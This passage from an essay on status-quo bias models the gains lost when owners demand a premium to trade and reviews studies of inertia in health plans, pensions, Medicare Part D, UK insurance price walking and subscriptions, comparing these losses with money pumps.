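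Now suppose one or both of them want a premium for parting with what they have, so they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least k. They then miss every gain smaller than k, for an expected loss of k²/2 − k³/3.

The last column of the table shows what happens if k is a fee on each trade, such as postage, instead of a premium.

| k | Trades that disappear | Gains lost, if k is a premium | Gains lost, if k is a fee |
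|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 10% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 88% |

A premium stops the trades with the least to gain, so a modest one blocks many trades at little cost. A fee costs more because it also takes money from everyone who still trades, as the collector's postage does. As with a premium, the only cost of status-quo bias that Samuelson and Zeckhauser count is the good decisions that people fail to make.

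The loss can still be large. In the first mug markets, students made only a fifth of the predicted trades. In this model, a premium of about 0.55 would reduce trade by that much and eliminate 58% of the gains. This is only a rough guide, because the students' values were not spread evenly from 0 to 1. The loss also depends on the form of the reluctance. If the buyer's value has to be at least twice the seller's, instead of exceeding it by a fixed amount, half the trades are lost but only a quarter of the gains.

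### Is the premium worth anything to the owner?

These figures treat the premium only as an obstacle to trade. But if a seller who parts with the mug really does go on missing it, and this is as bad for him as losing k, then a trade across a gap smaller than k would do more harm than good, and he loses nothing by refusing it.

The premium an owner demands sometimes reflects no extra value. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which 27 people each held a football card and one card, drawn at random, would win $50, so each card was worth about $1.85. People who were handed a card asked $1.96 on average to give it up, while people who picked their own asked $8.67. Picking a card doesn't improve its chances, so someone who refused $5 for it gave up a little over $3 on average.

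The mug falls somewhere between a lottery card and a family house. An owner may dislike handing it over, but if the feeling lasts an hour and the buyer would enjoy the mug for years, refusing the trade loses nearly all of the gain from trade. Munro and Sugden remark that a person who swapped his mug for chocolate would soon prefer the chocolate, which suggests that the feeling often passes quickly.

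### Improvements that take two steps

Status quo maintenance keeps the law student from losing her book voucher, but it can also stop her from getting one. Suppose she holds the law place without the voucher (A−) and can get the law place with the voucher (A) only by first switching to the philosophy place (B). She can't rank B against A−, so she refuses to switch and never reaches A.

Both the broker's trades and these begin with an offer to swap law for philosophy. If she considers only what she holds and what is on offer, she can't tell whether the next offer will leave her with a voucher. Her policy of refusing the swap protects her from the broker but also leaves her without the voucher.

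Missing one $10 voucher is a small loss, but a generous trader could take her round the cycle repeatedly, adding $10 each time, like a money pump in reverse, and she would miss all of it. The options she can reach only through B may also be worth much more than $10. Suppose the philosophy department gives scholarships only to students who already have a place there, and she would definitely prefer philosophy with a scholarship to law. By refusing philosophy, she loses the scholarship.

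One exception to her policy would be enough to get her the scholarship. Suppose she makes one arbitrary swap, from law to philosophy, and afterwards accepts only definite improvements. She then ends up with either philosophy or something she definitely prefers to it. If she definitely preferred her original law place to that outcome, she would also have to prefer law to philosophy, and she doesn't. So one arbitrary swap can't leave her with something definitely worse than she had at the start.

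She needs two arbitrary swaps to get the voucher, because $10 is too little to make her prefer A to B. Two such swaps could just as easily have taken her from A to A−. If she knew about both offers, she could plan the two swaps together, provided she then made the second despite having no preference for it. Thornley's rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down would also get her to A.

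An agent that can rank all its options may also get stuck at a point that depends on where it started, like the loss-averse owner with her mug.

### Too many options

Status quo maintenance tells the student to take A if she holds A− and A is directly available, but some people might not do even that. *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets* (Dean 2008) describes a *conflict model* in which an agent picks the best option if there is one, and otherwise may keep the status quo to avoid a difficult decision. In this model, a student who holds A− takes A when it is the only alternative offered. If she is offered both A and B, neither is best, so she may keep A− even though she definitely prefers A to A−.

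Dean also considers *information overload*, where having more options is enough to make people less able to compare them. To test both ideas, he had each participant choose a lottery, which became the status quo for a second choice from a larger or smaller set. People kept the lottery they had more often when the set was larger, even when the extra lotteries were clearly worse than others in the set and so made the choice no harder in principle. This favours information overload over conflict. It also means that people may keep an option when there are many to consider, even though they reliably choose a particular alternative over it when there are few.

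Dean suggests presenting a large choice as a series of small ones. That should help people with orderly preferences. But the dean in the three-contracts example also made one small offer after another, so this approach would do little for his candidate.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experimental results imply that a candidate who would get 25% of the vote in an evenly split four-way race with no incumbent would get 38.5% as the incumbent. In the 1980s, American households chose a long-distance telephone company by ballot, some from more than 15 options. Early returns suggested that 75% to 80% of all customers would choose AT&T, which most of them already had. AT&T was also much larger and better known than its rivals, which may explain part of its share. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conjecture that new rivals can sometimes make a dominant firm more dominant.

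### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the health plans of Harvard University's employees to find out whether inertia affects important decisions. In 1980 most employees had a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, which let them choose their own doctors. The university later added several new plans, mostly health maintenance organisations, which provide care through their own networks, and 9,185 employees had a plan by 1986.

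Few employees ever changed plans. An earlier study had found that about 3% switched each year, but that alone could mean that people liked what they had. The paper therefore compared employees who had first enrolled in 1979 or earlier with those who first enrolled in 1985 or 1986. The newer employees had no existing plan, so their choices show what people picked when they had nothing to switch from.

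| Age | New employees with Blue Cross/Blue Shield | Old employees with Blue Cross/Blue Shield |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Transfers between plans would have had to be more than ten times as common to bring the old employees' choices close to those of the new employees.

When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper plan with higher deductibles in 1985, 466 of its members switched to it, and new and old employees chose it about equally often. Those members could keep their doctors, while moving to one of the other plans might have meant finding new ones. The paper also suggests that people found it easier to make a small change within a familiar plan than to compare several unfamiliar ones. The employees who stayed in the original plan may therefore have done so because of status-quo bias or to keep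 their doctors, and we can't tell from the figures how many had each reason.

The same paper looks at a pension scheme for American university staff, where changing was free. Members split their contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds and similar investments. They could change the split for future contributions once a year, and almost all of those surveyed knew this. Only 28% had ever done so, and fewer than 2.5% did in a given year. Only a third felt that their original choice was informed, and a quarter called it a guess.

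Neither fees nor ignorance of the right to change can explain this. But long-standing and new members mostly divided their contributions similarly, so it is hard to show that staying put was a bias. The differences were clearest among older people. Among those aged 60 and over, 11% of long-standing members put three-quarters of their contributions into shares, compared with 5% of new members. Some of that 11% may have kept a division they chose when retirement was a long way off.

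### What employees lose by not choosing again

Unlike the previous two studies, *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel 2013) estimated the cost of inertia in money, for the employees of a large firm that had changed its health insurance. Premiums for the more comprehensive cover went up. Employees who joined that year chose a plan at the new prices, while many who had joined a year earlier already had the comprehensive plan and would keep it unless they switched. The two groups, of about 1,500 people each, were almost identical demographically, but the newcomers were much less likely to have comprehensive cover.

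Handel then estimated a model of people's choices that accounted for their health and their dislike of risk. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), his summary for a London School of Economics blog, puts the average loss from inertia at $2,032 a year. The comparison between the two groups is good evidence that already having a plan made a difference, but it does not show how much of the difference came from bias and how much from the bother of choosing again. If some of it came from that bother, the average loss was less than $2,032.

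Helping all employees choose better might not have made them all better off. Handel was concerned with *adverse selection*, in which the people who most want comprehensive insurance cost the most to insure. If healthier people leave the comprehensive plan, the average cost of insuring its remaining members rises, and so must its premium. He estimates that reducing inertia would have made this problem substantially worse. Employees who stayed in the wrong plan lost money, but part of that money held down the premiums of sicker colleagues.

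### Sellers who charge more to those who stay

The employees in Handel's study lost money because they kept their old plans after a different plan became the best choice. A seller can also cause this kind of loss deliberately, by attracting customers with a low price and raising it once they are unlikely to switch.

Ericson's *Consumer Inertia and Firm Pricing* (2014) studies Medicare Part D, the American scheme in which private insurers sell subsidised prescription drug cover, mainly to older people. He found that people tended to stay in their plans and that their initial default plan had a lasting effect. Theory predicts that insurers will respond by raising prices for existing members and introducing cheaper plans for new ones. Ericson found this pattern, with older plans costing about 10% more than comparable new ones.

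*The Impact of Consumer Inattention on Insurer Pricing* studies the same scheme and attributes the inertia to inattention. People rarely switched plans, and when they looked for one, they did not search thoroughly. The paper estimates that the average customer would save $1,050 over three years if everyone were attentive. A single attentive customer couldn't save the full amount, because she could move to the cheapest plan on sale, but premiums would fall generally only if many others were also ready to switch.

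Removing inertia can lower premiums enough to outweigh the harm from adverse selection that worried Handel. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* examined California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominated. Customers behaved as if switching cost them 44% of an average premium. The paper estimates that removing this inertia would worsen adverse selection but also reduce insurers' market power, lowering premiums by 13.2% and gaining each person $902 a year. The gains would be much smaller if the insurers had less market power to begin with, or if the exchange did not adjust payments to insurers for how sick their customers were.

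### A ban on charging loyal customers more

UK regulators call the practice *price walking*. In September 2018, the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about it to the competition authority, covering five markets that included home insurance. The authority recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, look for ways to tackle it, according to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices*.

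The FCA found that most firms used complex pricing methods to identify the home and motor insurance customers least likely to switch, and charged them more at each renewal. Some also made it difficult to stop automatic renewal, for example by requiring a phone call. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA found 6 million policyholders were paying high or very high margins, and that customers would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average price for their risk. If all of that saving would have gone to the 6 million, they overpaid by about £200 each on average.

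Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer a renewing customer a price no higher than they would offer the same person as a new customer. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) found that existing home insurance customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the rule and £49.17 more after it. The FCA does not think the remaining gap is mostly price walking.

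In motor insurance, existing customers are much safer to insure than new ones, so they should pay less. They paid only £20.76 less than new customers before the ban and £109.19 less afterwards. The gap widened mainly because new customers' average price rose by £111.14, at a time of high inflation, while existing customers' rose by £22.71.

The overall benefit was smaller than these changes suggest. After allowing for inflation and other influences, Chan and colleagues estimate that the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63. They found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. Loyal customers had partly been paying for the discounts that insurers offered to new ones, so a ban mainly helps people who stay, at the expense of people who switch often. But frequent switchers had also been losing time to searching and haggling every year. After the ban, long-standing customers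 left less often and recent customers left more often.

### Subscriptions that people have stopped wanting

A seller can profit from inertia without raising its price if customers keep paying for something they no longer use. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured how often this happens by looking at what people do when their bank card expires or is lost. A subscription normally continues unless the customer cancels it. After the card is replaced, the subscription usually stops unless the customer enters the new details, even though the service and its price are the same.

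The data, from a large American payment network, cover about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. The customers had all replaced a card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

The first model in "Selling Subscriptions" is based on the assumption that customers don't think about the subscription in most months. Under this model, the average customer considers whether to keep a service in only 18% of months, and sellers earn 87% more on average than they would if everyone considered it every month. The increase ranges from 14% to 230% across services. For the service with the largest increase, the average subscription lasts 14.2 months, but would last 3.9 if everyone paid attention. At $10 a month, the extra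 10.3 months would cost the average subscriber about $100.

The second model assumes that customers pay attention every month but find cancelling a hassle. Under this model, estimated revenue is 120% higher than it would be if subscriptions ended every month unless the customer renewed. The extra revenue isn't a measure of waste, because some people who had to renew each month would give up a service they still liked to avoid the nuisance.

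Both models fit the data fairly well, so the card replacements can't show which one is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger factor, because the cost of cancelling some services would otherwise have to be implausibly high, and because earlier studies that compared the two found inattention more important. They also cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their spending on subscriptions. Neither model includes a preference for the status quo itself, so some of the effect attributed to inattention or hassle may be the bias that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in questionnaires.

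The estimates also treat the set of original subscribers as fixed. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers foresee that they will forget to cancel and therefore don't subscribe.

The best remedy depends on why people don't cancel. Requiring them to renew actively from time to time would help if they forget, but if cancelling is a real nuisance, making it easier would be better, because being asked to renew is a nuisance too. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

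### Comparing the losses

A refused trade costs at most the gain it would have brought. The owner who turned down $5 for a mug worth $4 to her lost $1, and if the buyer repeated the offer every week for a year and she kept refusing, she would still have lost only $1. Losses from a money pump grow with each round, so the print dealer could keep taking $6 from the collector until the collector ran out of money.

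A price that rises for people who stay is more like a money pump. Suppose a customer will leave her insurer only if she would save more than $50 a year. Her insurer can charge her $50 a year more than its rivals without losing her. After twenty years, she has paid $1,000 more than someone who switched at the start, for the same cover. Her yearly loss is limited to the saving that would make her switch, but the total grows for as long as she stays.

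The most she can lose rises with her reluctance to leave, because an insurer with an automatic renewal needs her only to do nothing. If she would leave only to save at least $100, she could lose $2,000. The collector's reluctance had the opposite effect, because a dealer needs his customer to accept an exchange, and reluctance makes that more expensive.

The earlier defences assume that an agent that does nothing keeps what it has. But someone with a subscription who does nothing loses money every month. She can still meet Munro and Sugden's acyclicity condition, because it concerns only the exchanges she accepts.

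A customer who followed status quo maintenance and knew the prices would switch to an insurer offering the same cover for less, since that is a definite improvement. She would stay only if the rival's policy were hard to compare with her own, for instance because it covered more in one respect and less in another. An insurer that wanted to keep such customers at a high price could make its policies slightly different from everyone else's.

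The agent could also treat each renewal of her policy as a new purchase, so that the status quo is keeping her money and having no policy. Her reluctance to trade would then work against the seller, as it does when a subscriber has to enter a new card number. But she might lose a policy she wanted, just as some people who dropped a subscription when their card expired may have liked the service and never got round to entering the new details.
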